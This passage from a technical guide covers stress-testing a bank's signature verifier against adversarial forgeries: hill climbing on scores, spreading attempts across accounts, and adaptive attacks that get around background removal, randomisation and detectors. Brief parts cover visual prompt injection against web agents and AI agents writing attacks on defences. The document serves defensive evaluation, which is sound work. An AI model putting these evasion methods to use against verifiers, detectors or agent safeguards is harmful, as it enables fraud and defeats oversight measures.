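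Altering both images makes sense for ballots, where the system looks for several papers marked by one person and a cheat would have made all the marks. At a bank, only an insider could alter the stored reference, and an insider could probably find a simpler way to commit fraud. Zhao and colleagues did not test pairs with only one altered image, so their results don't show what an outsider could do.

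The researchers' generator also could not target a chosen customer. It processes each image without seeing the other one in the pair, so it would change a thief's signature in the same way whichever account the thief wanted to use. This matters less with skilled forgeries, because the forger has already imitated a particular person's signature. The researchers split the pairs at random between training and testing the generator, so the same people's signatures, and possibly the same images, could appear in both sets. A test for the bank would need people whose signatures were not used in training, one altered image per pair, and separate counts of false acceptances and false rejections.

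### Getting the changes into the bank's system

Most of these attacks produce lists of numbers, which the attacker still has to turn into a file or a piece of paper. Hafemann and colleagues computed their success rates using fractional pixel values such as 103.4, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. Rounding weakens an attack that has only just crossed the threshold. This doesn't protect the bank, because the attacker can repair the damage by adjusting one pixel at a time and checking the result on a copy of the model. The repair takes more computing time, but Carlini and Wagner reported that it worked for all of their images.

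Rounding would stop some attacks completely. The decision-based attack on the CLBP verifier with a curved boundary got every genuine signature rejected, but its average change was about a billionth of a pixel level, which is too small for any ordinary image file to store.

The bank's software would also process an injected file before scoring it, perhaps by centring and shrinking the signature and removing the background. These steps can shift or erase the attacker's changes. Hafemann and colleagues made their main measurements on images that had already been through them. An attacker with only a modified app has to make the changes before these steps, and the changes may not survive.

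Some systems reduce each image to pure black and white, as Bird's verifier did. This removes most faint changes, and any that remain switch a pixel between black and white. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) show that attacks can still succeed. Their program flips only pixels on the edges of strokes, where a slightly ragged line attracts little attention, and picks those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer.

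The researchers used this attack to fool commercial cheque-reading software, licensed from companies that supply most of the major US banks. The software reads the amount in figures and in words separately and flags the cheque if the two disagree, so the attack had to produce the same wrong amount in both places. The researchers attacked the amounts, not the signatures, and the software gave them confidence scores that the bank's app wouldn't show. Still, the study shows that small changes to a black-and-white image can fool software in commercial use.

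An attacker working on paper faces stricter limits, because printing over a handwritten signature can only add ink, so δ can't be negative. In early trials, Hafemann and colleagues found that attacks under this restriction needed about 50% more noise, measured by RMSE. If the same increase applied to the skilled forgeries that needed an RMSE of 3.19, they would need about 4.8. The attacker could avoid the restriction by printing the whole signature, but then a person holding the cheque might notice that it hadn't been signed with a pen.

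The printed changes must also still fool the model after the phone photographs them. A slight rotation or shift moves the changes to different pixels, and attacks that allow for this usually need still more noise. Researchers have fooled classifiers with altered photographs of objects that were printed and photographed again, so the problem can be overcome. Hafemann and colleagues left a full test of printed signatures to future work.

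The bank could measure these losses in stages. It would take 100 skilled forgeries that its verifier rejects and alter them using the model the attacker would have. It would then count how many the verifier accepts as raw numbers, as image files sent through the whole app, and as photographs of printed cheques. It should put the unaltered forgeries through the same stages, since a rejected forgery may pass only because the second photograph is slightly different. If the verifier accepts 12 altered printouts and nine unaltered ones, the alterations have added very little.

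## Testing attackers who learn from the verifier's answers

An attacker without a copy of the model can still learn from the verifier's answers. The bank's practised forger can submit a cheque, see the app refuse it, change the signature and try again. How quickly the forgeries improve depends on what the forger sees after each attempt and how many attempts the bank allows.

### Three kinds of feedback

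| Feedback | What the attacker learns | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical score | Whether a small change helped, even if the verifier still refuses the forgery | The number of submissions |
| Accepted or refused | Whether the forgery passed the threshold | Most changes don't alter the answer |
| A clerk's decision, days later | Whether the forgery passed, and perhaps why it failed | Time, and the risk that the clerk reports a fraud |

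A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the verifier accepts 5% of forgeries, a plain "accepted" or "refused" carries an average of only

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits,

because the attacker expected a refusal anyway.

Plain accept-or-refuse answers are more useful to someone who already has an image that the verifier accepts. That person can blend it with a refused image and use each answer to halve the range of blends in which the answer changes. After ten submissions, the remaining range is less than a thousandth of the original. A forger whose cheques have all been refused has no accepted image for the target, though a forger with an account at the bank could experiment with their own signature.

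No published experiment seems to have measured how much signature forgers learn from a clerk. If the clerk takes two days to respond and the customer notices the chequebook is missing after a week, the thief gets about three tries. But the thief learns more useful information from a clerk who mentions that the surname looks wrong than from a score.

### Hill climbing

The standard way to use scores is hill climbing, in which the attacker changes the input, submits it and keeps the change only if the score rises. *Hill-climbing and brute-force attacks on biometric systems* (Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that attacks fingerprint systems this way, starting with random data and stopping when the score passes the threshold.

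Suppose the bank's app displayed scores and a forger's first attempt scored 58, where the threshold is 70.

| Submission | Change | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 58 | Use as the starting point |
| 2 | Lean the letters further right | 64 | Keep the change |
| 3 | Shorten the last stroke | 61 | Undo the change |
| 4 | Enlarge the first capital | 67 | Keep the change |
| 5 | Join the last two letters | 71 | Stop, since the verifier accepts |

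Without scores, the first four results would all have been refusals, and the forger couldn't have told which changes helped. The bank's rule would also have sent the fourth cheque to a clerk.

Hill climbing can get stuck on a forgery that no small change improves, but a better starting point makes this less likely. The tutorial *hill climbing* (2017) combines the method with a "wolf attack", which searches a large collection of real samples for the one closest to the target's.

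Galbally, Fiérrez-Aguilar and Ortega-Garcia (2007), in *Bayesian Hill-Climbing Attack and Its Application to Signature Verification*, introduced a version that works with many candidates at once. It attacks verifiers that describe every signature with a fixed list of features, such as the total writing time:

1. Measure the features of other people's signatures and compute their average and spread. Call this distribution G.
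2. Draw N random lists of features from G and submit each one for a score.
3. Compute the average and spread of the M lists with the highest scores. Call this distribution L.
4. Blend G and L, with a number α between 0 and 1 setting the weight of L.
5. Use the blend as the new G and repeat from step 2, until a score passes the threshold or the attempts run out.

If signatures in G take four seconds on average and the best-scoring lists average three, then with α = 0.5 the next round would centre on about 3.5 seconds.

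This attack sends lists of features straight to the part of the verifier that compares them. Someone with a modified version of the bank's app could send any image, but could not send a list of features if the bank computes them on its own server.

### Accounts broken and attempts needed

Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2009), in *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System*, report that the method had worked very well against an online signature verifier, and give detailed results for faces. They attacked 200 accounts with up to 25,000 comparisons each, starting from the faces of 70 other people. The last column of the table gives the average number of comparisons an attacker would need if they only tried other people's faces, which is 1 divided by the false acceptance rate (FAR).

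| FAR, other people's faces | False rejection rate | Accounts broken | Average comparisons, hill climbing | Average comparisons, trying faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 99.0% | 840 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 30% | 98.5% | 1,068 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 86.0% | 4,492 | 10,000 |

Hill climbing saved only 16% of the comparisons at the loosest threshold but more than half at the strictest, and it required far fewer real faces. Its success clearly depended on learning from the scores. At the strictest threshold, the program broke none of the 200 accounts with α = 0, which does not use the scores when drawing new candidates, but broke 20% with α = 1, which does not use the general population after the first round.

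The 28 accounts that the attack failed to break at the strictest threshold belonged to people whose own later photographs also failed to match. Galbally and colleagues conclude that the attack broke every account that would have been usable in practice.

For online signatures, Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2011), in *Hill-Climbing Attack Based on the Uphill Simplex Algorithm*, attacked a feature-based verifier using data from 330 people in MCYT and 400 in BiosecurID. Their method keeps a group of candidates and repeatedly replaces weak ones, typically with candidates on the opposite side of the others. Over 90% of the attacks succeeded, and they needed what the researchers call a remarkably low number of scores.

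A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because even a "low" number can mean hundreds of scores. *Cancellable Template Design for Privacy-Preserving EEG Biometric Authentication Systems* (2022), a study of verification by brain signals, defines success as breaking an account within 20,000 attempts and also measures the average number of attempts needed. The attack broke about 90% of accounts in one case and 36% in another. A bank that blocks an account after three refusals would need the success rate within three attempts, which could be close to zero in both cases.

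Some attacks use scores without hill climbing. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) describes methods that submit fake samples chosen in advance and work out the stored data from the scores. Hafemann and colleagues' linear SVM shows why this can work. Its score, s = wᵀφ(X) + b, has 2,049 unknowns: the 2,048 weights in w and the offset b. An attacker with the published feature extractor could compute φ(X) for 2,049 sufficiently different signatures, submit them, solve the resulting equations for w and b, and then compute a white-box attack. Solving the equations requires exact scores and nearly 700 times as many submissions as the bank allows on one account.

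### Whether attackers see scores

Ballard and colleagues rejected this line of research for signatures in 2006. They were responding to an attack by Yamazaki and colleagues that assumed the system would reveal how close each match was. Ballard and colleagues called that assumption "clearly unrealistic".

The objection is convincing for a customer-facing service like the bank's app, which has no reason to display a score. There seems to be no public survey of which signature products display scores, and to whom. Some commercial software does produce scores. The verifier that Belem de Oliveira and Guest tested displayed one after every attempt, and the cheque-reading software that Balkanski and colleagues attacked returned confidence scores. Staff may need scores to set a threshold or review doubtful cases, so an insider could see them even if customers can't.

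An attacker can also get scores from a copy of the verifier. According to the *hill climbing* tutorial, someone with the same software kit as the target system can run the search on that kit. The copy wouldn't contain the system's stored references, so the attacker would have to enrol other signatures by the victim and hope that a forgery that passes on the copy also passes at the bank. Muramatsu (2010) studied a similar threat to online verifiers in *Hill-Climbing Attacks and Robust Online Signature Verification Algorithm against Hill-Climbing Attacks*. The attacker improves forgeries by hill climbing away from the target system and submits only the results. The bank's limit of three attempts would then apply only to the finished forgeries, not to the thousands of trials used to make them.

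Hiding the score isn't always enough either. In *Vulnerabilities in Biometric Encryption Systems*, Adler describes systems that use a biometric image to unlock a secret. These systems can leak enough other information for an attacker to calculate a substitute for the score, then repeatedly alter an image and keep the changes that raise it.

### The cost of searching against a modern verifier

Zhao and colleagues compared their trained generator with a search that uses only the verifier's similarity scores. The search estimates the gradient by testing small random changes. In a common version, the attacker adds a random pattern u to the image X, subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two scores. After n patterns, the estimate is

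g ≈ (1 / 2σn) Σ [s(X + σuᵢ) − s(X − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the changes. Patterns that raise the score pull the estimate in their direction. Each pattern costs two submissions, and the attacker needs a new estimate after every step.

The search made 851,904 queries to attack 1,972 pairs of ballot marks, or 432 per pair, and took almost six hours. The verifier's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.9%. If the test had equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the sum of the FAR and the false rejection rate rose by about seven percentage points. Zhao and colleagues list an "overall attack success" of 65.6%, but they don't define it, and it's hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 91.9%.

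Achieving this modest effect would take an attacker 432 queries, which is 144 times the bank's limit of three submissions per account. The search was only a baseline, so a better one might need fewer queries. But three submissions are too few to estimate the effect of changing thousands of pixels, and the bank's app doesn't return a score. The technical outsider would do better to compute the changes on a substitute model and use the three submissions to test the results.

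Human forgers may need fewer attempts than a program because they can see what is wrong with a forgery. In Belem de Oliveira and Guest's study, forgers usually got better at forging simple signatures within five attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker doesn't have to learn anything to benefit from several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

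P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At the bank's FAR of 5% for skilled forgeries, three attempts give 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, and ten give 40.1%.

Attempt limits designed for PINs can be much too high for signatures. *When Human cognitive modeling meets PINs* (2018) lists limits of three attempts for payment cards, ten before an iOS device resets itself, and 100 consecutive failures in official guidelines of the time. Someone who makes 100 different guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 1% chance of success, while a forger who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

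Real attempts are seldom independent. If the forger submits the same file three times, most verifiers will give the same answer each time, and the overall chance stays at 5%. In general,

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃),

where p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first has failed, and p₃ is the chance that the third succeeds given that both have failed. A refusal may mean that the forger is bad at this particular signature. If the chances fall from 5% to 3% and then 2%, P is 9.7%. If the forger learns from each refusal and the chances rise from 5% to 10% and then 20%, P is 31.6%. The bank can't work out which case applies from a FAR measured on single forgeries. It has to let forgers make three attempts in a row and count how many succeed by the third.

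The bank also has to decide when to reset the count of refusals. At a false rejection rate of 5%, a customer who writes 60 cheques a year will have three refused on average, so a count that never reset would eventually send most customers' cheques to a clerk. But resetting it after every accepted cheque could let a forger stay under the limit. *Experimental Study of DIGIPASS GO3 and the Security of Authentication* (2015) describes an attacker who guesses one-time passwords, stops one short of the limit, and waits for the customer to log in before guessing again. A forger could likewise try two cheques after each genuine one. Twelve such rounds would allow 24 attempts and, if these were independent, a 70.8% chance of success. Counting all refusals over the past month, whether or not the bank accepted a cheque in between, would slow this attack considerably.

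### Spreading attempts over many accounts

A limit on each account does little against an attacker who has many targets. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) calls a daily limit per user one of the simplest and most effective defences against hill climbing, but notes that attackers usually attack several users in parallel.

Suppose a forger makes one attempt on each of 50 accounts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 92.3%, and no account has more than one refusal, below the limit of three. Using all three attempts on each account would succeed on about seven of the 50 accounts on average. The bank's verifier accepts only 0.1% of random forgeries, but an attacker who submitted one on each of 1,000 accounts would still have a 63.2% chance of at least one success. Getting 1,000 people's cheques would be difficult, however.

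Spreading attempts across accounts makes hill climbing harder, but the attacker can still apply some lessons from one account to another, such as which paper photographs well or whether the verifier tolerates shaky lines.

The bank can also count refusals by depositor. A thief has to pay the stolen money into some account, so 50 cheques from different customers deposited into one account would stand out. The thief could open more accounts, but that takes time and money. A test should include this count if the bank relies on it.

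### Rounding and hiding scores

If staff or partner companies need scores, the bank can make them less informative, for example by having the app round them down to the nearest ten. The app would then show 50, 60, 60, 60 and 70 for the five submissions in the earlier example. The forger would know that the second change helped but couldn't tell that the third did harm or that the fourth helped. The verifier would still use the exact scores, so its decisions would stay the same.

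Maiorana, Hine and Campisi (2015), in *Hill-Climbing Attacks on Multibiometrics Recognition Systems*, tested score rounding with unequal steps on systems that combine several biometrics, including online signatures. They measured both the attack's success rate and the average number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because rounding may only slow down a forger, who could make larger changes, or several at once, until the displayed score moves. Galbally (2009), in *Vulnerabilities and Attack Protection in Security Systems Based on Biometric Recognition*, also studied rounding for fingerprints and faces, but for signatures compared the features that best resist hill climbing with those that give the lowest error rates.

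*Security in biometric systems* suggests returning false scores that don't affect the decision. If the system adds new random noise each time, an attacker can average it out by submitting the same forgery repeatedly. Averaging the scores from 25 submissions cuts the typical error to a fifth.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of authentication by paper texture, recommends limiting attempts or changing how the system measures similarity. It suggests using correlation rather than ordinary distances, because distances leak information about the stored data. But the face verifier that Galbally and colleagues broke used a correlation score, so changing the measure may not protect a system if attackers can still see the result.

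### What to record

A tester should record the conditions of the search along with its success rate. The entries below are for the bank's practised forger.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Accepted or refused within a minute, with no score or reason |
| Attempts | Up to three per account, with 50 accounts and 150 attempts in total |
| Lockout | A clerk checks further cheques after three refusals in a month; accepted cheques don't reset the count |
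| Limits across accounts | Ten refusals per depositor |
| Trials elsewhere | None; the forger has no copy of the verifier |
| Results | Accounts broken by the first, second and third attempts |

To test against an insider who can see scores, the bank should run the same search with exact scores, rounded scores and no scores, using the same targets and starting forgeries. It should report how many accounts each search breaks within three, 100 and 1,000 attempts, since rounding could make a large difference at 100 attempts and almost none at 1,000. The bank should also count how many genuine customers the lockout sends to a clerk, because a stricter limit would inconvenience them too.

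## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Suppose the bank finds that some altered images fool its verifier, and adds a defence. If it submitted the same images again and they were rejected, that would show only that images computed for the old verifier don't work on the new one. An attacker who knew about the defence would compute new images. Bird's retest of a retrained verifier had the same weakness, because it used the same machines and generator as before.

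*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been fully specified. The attacker can use any knowledge of the defence that the threat model allows. A bank that changes its defence after the test has to attack the new version too.

### Removing the background

Hafemann and colleagues tested a defence that suits signatures better than photographs, because a signature has a clear boundary between ink and blank paper. The defence uses Otsu's method to pick a threshold from the image's own pixel values, then sets every pixel below the threshold to 0. If the threshold is 50, a blank pixel that the attack darkened to 12 goes back to 0, but one darkened to 60 stays at 60. An ink pixel changed from 180 to 165 also keeps its new value.

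The researchers computed altered images with full knowledge of the network and the SVM, removed the background, and scored the images again. They did this for plain SigNet and for two versions trained to resist altered images. One version had trained on images altered in a single step, using several networks. The other used a method by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that trains on the most damaging changes it can find. The table gives results for the Carlini and Wagner attack with a linear SVM. (All three networks had the smaller training set from the earlier transfer experiment.)

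| Network | Starting forgery | Average change (RMSE) | Accepted before removal | Accepted after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SigNet | Skilled | 2.99 | 100% | 12.07% |
| Single-step training | Skilled | 4.71 | 100% | 21.84% |
| Madry training | Skilled | 6.18 | 100% | 77.01% |
| Plain SigNet | Random | 5.98 | 98.85% | 0% |
| Single-step training | Random | 8.61 | 93.10% | 7.47% |
| Madry training | Random | 10.81 | 98.28% | 45.40% |

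For each kind of starting forgery, more attacks survived on the networks that required larger changes, probably because larger changes leave more pixels above the threshold. But size can't be the whole explanation, because random forgeries needed an RMSE of 5.98 on plain SigNet, close to the 6.18 that skilled forgeries needed on the Madry network, yet none of those random forgeries survived. A random forgery starts further from the target's signature, so perhaps more of the change has to survive for the verifier to accept it.

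The 12.07% figure also understates the danger to plain SigNet, because the one-step attack, FGM, still succeeded on 31.03% of skilled forgeries after background removal, down from 40.80% before it. A bank that retested only the attack that had worked best on the undefended verifier would have missed this.

These figures are for an attacker who knows every weight in the network but doesn't know that the program removes the background. This is an odd threat model, because the published description of SigNet includes that step. Hafemann and colleagues say background removal can't count as a robust defence, since an attacker who knows about it can allow for it.

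### A procedure for attacking the defence

The bank can test a defence in five steps:

1. State what the defence should achieve, and against whom.
2. Find the component that the defence relies on.
3. Design an attack on that component.
4. Check that the attack's optimisation works.
5. Confirm that more effort never lowers the success rate.

The claim has to be specific enough for a test to disprove it. The bank might claim that an insider with a copy of the model, making changes of up to RMSE 5, can get the verifier to accept at most 10% of the skilled forgeries it had rejected, and that the verifier still rejects only 5% of genuine signatures. Without the limit on rejected genuine signatures, a verifier that rejected everything would pass.

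Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that complicated defences often depend on one or two components, and that attacking only those components can be simpler and more effective. Background removal depends on the threshold below which pixel values are set to 0. A slight change to a blank pixel doesn't change the score, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and doesn't indicate whether darkening it would help the attack.

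Athalye and colleagues get around this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. Let g be the background removal and s the verifier's score. The attack runs the image through both as usual, but when it works backwards to find the gradient, it treats g as if it had left the image unchanged:

∇s(g(X)) ≈ ∇s(Z), where Z = g(X).

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but over many steps the approximation is usually good enough.

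Hafemann and colleagues suggest another approach, adding only pixels darker than the threshold. They note that this makes the search harder, because a pixel has to jump from 0 to above the threshold. The attacker could also change only the ink, as Beerens and Higham did with digits. Otsu's method computes a new threshold for every image, and added dark pixels may shift it, so the attack has to recompute it.

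The attack also needs a suitable loss function. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack, and they found that many tests of defences used inconsistent losses. The score before background removal is an inconsistent loss because an image can score well before the removal and badly after it, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. The bank should compute the score after the whole process and let the attack overshoot the threshold by various margins, in case small errors undo a narrow success.

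### Checking that the attack works

A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is bad. Athalye and colleagues list signs of a bad attack, which the bank can turn into checks:

| Check | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Compare one large step with many small steps | Many steps succeed at least as often |
| Compare full knowledge with a substitute model | Full knowledge succeeds at least as often |
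| Remove the limit on the size of the change | Every forgery passes |
| Try a large number of random changes | They find no successes that the gradient attack misses |
| Raise the limit on the size of the change | The success rate rises |

The background-removal results fail the first check, since FGM did better than the Carlini and Wagner attack. The third check is easy to interpret for signatures because an attack with no limit on how much it changes the image could turn the forgery into an exact copy of one of the target's genuine signatures, which the verifier should accept. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty. This check might have explained why six standard attacks never got a forgery past the Siamese SigNet.

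The tester should keep the best result for each forgery, so that more effort can't lower the success rate. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 12 of 100 forgeries. If the two sets of 12 don't overlap, an attacker who can use both attacks succeeds on 24. An insider with a copy of the model can check which version of a forgery works before submitting it, so the insider's success rate is 24%. An outsider has to guess which version works or use up some of the three submissions finding out.

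### Training on altered images

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on altered images. Madry's method chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise

average over (X, y) of max J(X + δ, y, θ), where ‖δ‖₂ < ε.

For each training image X with correct answer y, the program looks for the change δ, within the limit ε, that raises the loss J the most. It then adjusts the network to reduce that loss. Hafemann and colleagues used this method to train the feature extractor and trained the SVMs as usual. When they tried higher limits, the network got worse at its ordinary task.

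The training made attacks easier to see but did not stop them. Starting from random forgeries, the Carlini and Wagner attack had to change the image by an average of 10.81 instead of 5.98, but it succeeded about as often. The extra noise therefore protects the bank only if a clerk looks at the image and notices it.

The effect on other attacks depended on the attacker's goal. These results are for FGM and a linear SVM:

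| Attacker's knowledge and goal | Plain SigNet | Madry training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything; skilled forgery accepted | 40.80% | 48.85% |
| Substitute network; skilled forgery accepted | 2.30% | 8.05% |
| Substitute network; genuine signature rejected | 60.34% | 22.99% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against forced rejections, but FGM got more forgeries accepted than before. When the attacker used a substitute network, the number rose from about four to 14. These counts are small, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it would still worry a bank that had bought the defence to stop forgers. The substitute was trained without the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence would use adversarial training on the substitute too, and the experiment didn't include that attack.

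The attacker had to make larger changes against the Madry network, and these happened to survive background removal, which the attacker didn't know about. An attacker who knew about it would make changes that survive on plain SigNet too, and the Madry network might then be the safer of the two. The 77.01% and 12.07% therefore don't show that adversarial training makes background removal less useful.

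### Random transformations

A verifier can also transform each image at random before scoring it, for example by shifting or resizing it slightly, in the hope of disrupting carefully placed changes. Zhao and colleagues tried random transformations against their trained attack generator, using pairs of ballot marks:

| Setting | Accuracy, unaltered pairs | Accuracy, attacked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.954 | 0.363 |
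| Random transformation | 0.939 | 0.480 |

The defence raised accuracy, but only to 0.480, below the 0.5 that guessing would give. It also made the verifier slightly worse on unaltered pairs. Zhao and colleagues don't name the transformations or describe adapting the attack to them. The attacker therefore appears not to have known about the defence, and one who did would probably push accuracy lower.

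The standard way to adapt is called expectation over transformation. Instead of computing the gradient for one version of the image, the attack averages it over n random transformations t:

∇ E[s(t(X))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇s(tᵢ(X)).

Zhao and colleagues could have adapted their generator to favour changes that work under most transformations by transforming the altered images at random during training.

Athalye and colleagues used this method against a classifier that randomly resized each photograph and added a random border. The designers' strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack covering many more random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging over the transformations reduced accuracy to 0.0%. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar problem with simple defences for AI agents that receive pages as images. In a test on only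 60 pages, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with image compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise when the attacker knew which transformation the agent applied.

A randomised verifier may reject a file once and accept it later. If a forgery passes under 40% of the transformations, an attacker who submits it three times has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% chance of success. The bank should therefore test a randomised verifier by submitting each file three times.

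### The record of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven worked by making gradients useless to an attacker, often unintentionally. The researchers got around six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences, whose claims held up, used adversarial training.

Combining defences didn't always help. One defence represented each pixel value as a string of zeros and ones, and its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The designers had trained their model against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

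Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and all 13 failed against better attacks. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. But it does show that a designer's report of testing an adaptive attack is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

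Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say progress is still slow, even in defending against small changes to images, partly because of poor testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises tests of language-model defences for relying on fixed sets of malicious prompts or on generic attacks given little computing time.

A fixed test can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that use websites, where attackers put misleading instructions on the page. For one type of agent, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time against a defence called SnapGuard and 70.4% against one called DeAction. With adaptive attacks, the rates rose to 80.6% and 74.1%. A buyer relying on the fixed test would have chosen SnapGuard,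 although DeAction did slightly better against adaptive attacks.

### Certified defences

Some defences, called certified defences, come with a mathematical proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's decision on a given image, whatever method the attacker uses. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with provable claims out of their study, so their results aren't evidence against certified defences.

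A valid proof, or certificate, ends the cycle of attack and repair for the changes it covers. But if an attack gets a forgery accepted with a change of RMSE 6.18, no certificate for that forgery could cover changes that large. A certificate also would not protect the bank from forgeries that its verifier already accepts, since it would only guarantee that the verifier also accepts slightly altered versions of them.

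Certificates for small changes also say little about better handwriting. Suppose a forger redraws one stroke, so that 300 pixels lose ink with a value of 200 and 300 blank pixels gain it. In an image of 33,000 pixels, the RMSE is

√(600 × 200² / 33,000) ≈ 27,

several times larger than the changes in Hafemann and colleagues' attacks. A certificate against faint noise wouldn't rule this out, and the bank would still have to test with human forgers. There also seems to be no published signature verifier with such a certificate.

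### Defences that detect attacks

Other defences use a detector to flag suspicious images. The attacker then has to fool the verifier and the detector at once, which can be harder, but the detector can also be attacked.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes an image classifier with a detector, and an adaptive attack on it by the defence's own designers. The attack maximises

J(X̃, y) − β max(0, p(X̃) − τ).

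J is the classifier's loss on the altered image X̃, p is the detector's response, and τ is the level at which the detector raises an alarm. The penalty applies only when p exceeds τ, and β sets its weight. With β = 0, the attack did not account for the detector, and the defended classifier was right 39.6% of the time. With β = 0.1, its accuracy fell to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% for an undefended classifier under the same attack. With β = 1, its accuracy rose to 34.7%, because the attack gave too much weight to avoiding the detector.

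The detector still helped somewhat, but a tester who tried only β = 1 would have overestimated the defence. Accuracy could be even lower at a value of β that the designers didn't report. The bank should try many values of β and keep the best attack on each image.

Athalye and colleagues found that one detector missed altered images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even though the attacker had ignored the detector when computing them. Tramèr and colleagues often beat detectors by choosing an ordinary image of another class and altering the attacked image until its features inside the network matched. Against the bank, an attacker could match the features of a genuine signature by the target, and a detector that relied on those features would have little basis for flagging the forgery.

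*What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a filter that detects manipulated web pages. Only 19.6% of adapted samples got past the filter, and only 8.4% also misled the system behind it. But the attacker computed the changes on substitute models, and that kind of test would make even an undefended SigNet look safe, since only 2.30% of forgeries passed when the attacker used a substitute network. The result is relevant to the bank's technical outsider but is weak evidence about an insider who can copy the detector.

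An attacker who adapts to a defence doesn't always defeat it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences for AI agents with adaptive attacks and found that some still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model. The bank's limit of three refusals is similar. It doesn't depend on recognising an altered image, so an attacker can't get around it by changing pixels, though attacking more accounts might work.

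### Attacks that AI agents devise

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single attack worked on every defence. An AI agent might get around this by reading each defence's code and writing a new attack for it. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well agents do this for image classifiers. Their best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. The strongest single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones.

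An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where agents got stuck. It used 51 real defences and counted a defence as broken if accuracy fell below half its original level. The best agent on real code got 31 defences running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. When gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never correctly fixed the problem. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a programming library. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

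Newer agents may do much better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

The bank could run an agent before paying an expert, but it shouldn't make too much of the agent's failure. Suppose the bank thinks there is an 80% chance that someone could break its defence, and that the agent would succeed against 37% of breakable defences. If the agent fails, the chance that the defence is breakable only falls to

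(0.8 × 0.63) / (0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2) ≈ 72%.

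## Turning attack results into an estimate of risk

After testing several kinds of forgery, the hypothetical bank might have these results for its verifier at threshold 70:

| Forgery | Accepted | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Skilled, by untrained volunteers | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Skilled, by practised forgers | 16 of 80 | 20% |
| Generated, submitted as files | 50 of 200 | 25% |
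| Generated, printed and photographed | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Generated, drawn by a machine | 12 of 200 | 6% |

The verifier accepted 119 of the 1,880 forgeries, or 6.3%, but that average depends on the mix of forgeries and doesn't describe any particular attacker. The bank should report each row separately and state the worst result for each attacker. The worst result is 20% for an attacker who has to photograph a paper cheque and 25% for one who can inject files.

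ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), an international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, gives a similar example of two systems, one that detects 90% of attacks and one that detects 85%. The first catches every fake made by nine methods and none made by a tenth, while the second catches 85% of the fakes made by each method. An attacker who discovers the tenth method gets past the first system every time, so the first system is less secure. But if something else stops attackers from using that method, the first system is better.

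The worst result can also be too high by chance. Suppose the bank tested ten kinds of forgery, 25 of each, and the true FAR was 5% for all of them. There would be a 29% chance that the verifier accepted at least four of the 25 forgeries (16%) for at least one kind. The bank should therefore repeat the worst attack with new forgeries before reporting its rate.

### What small samples can show

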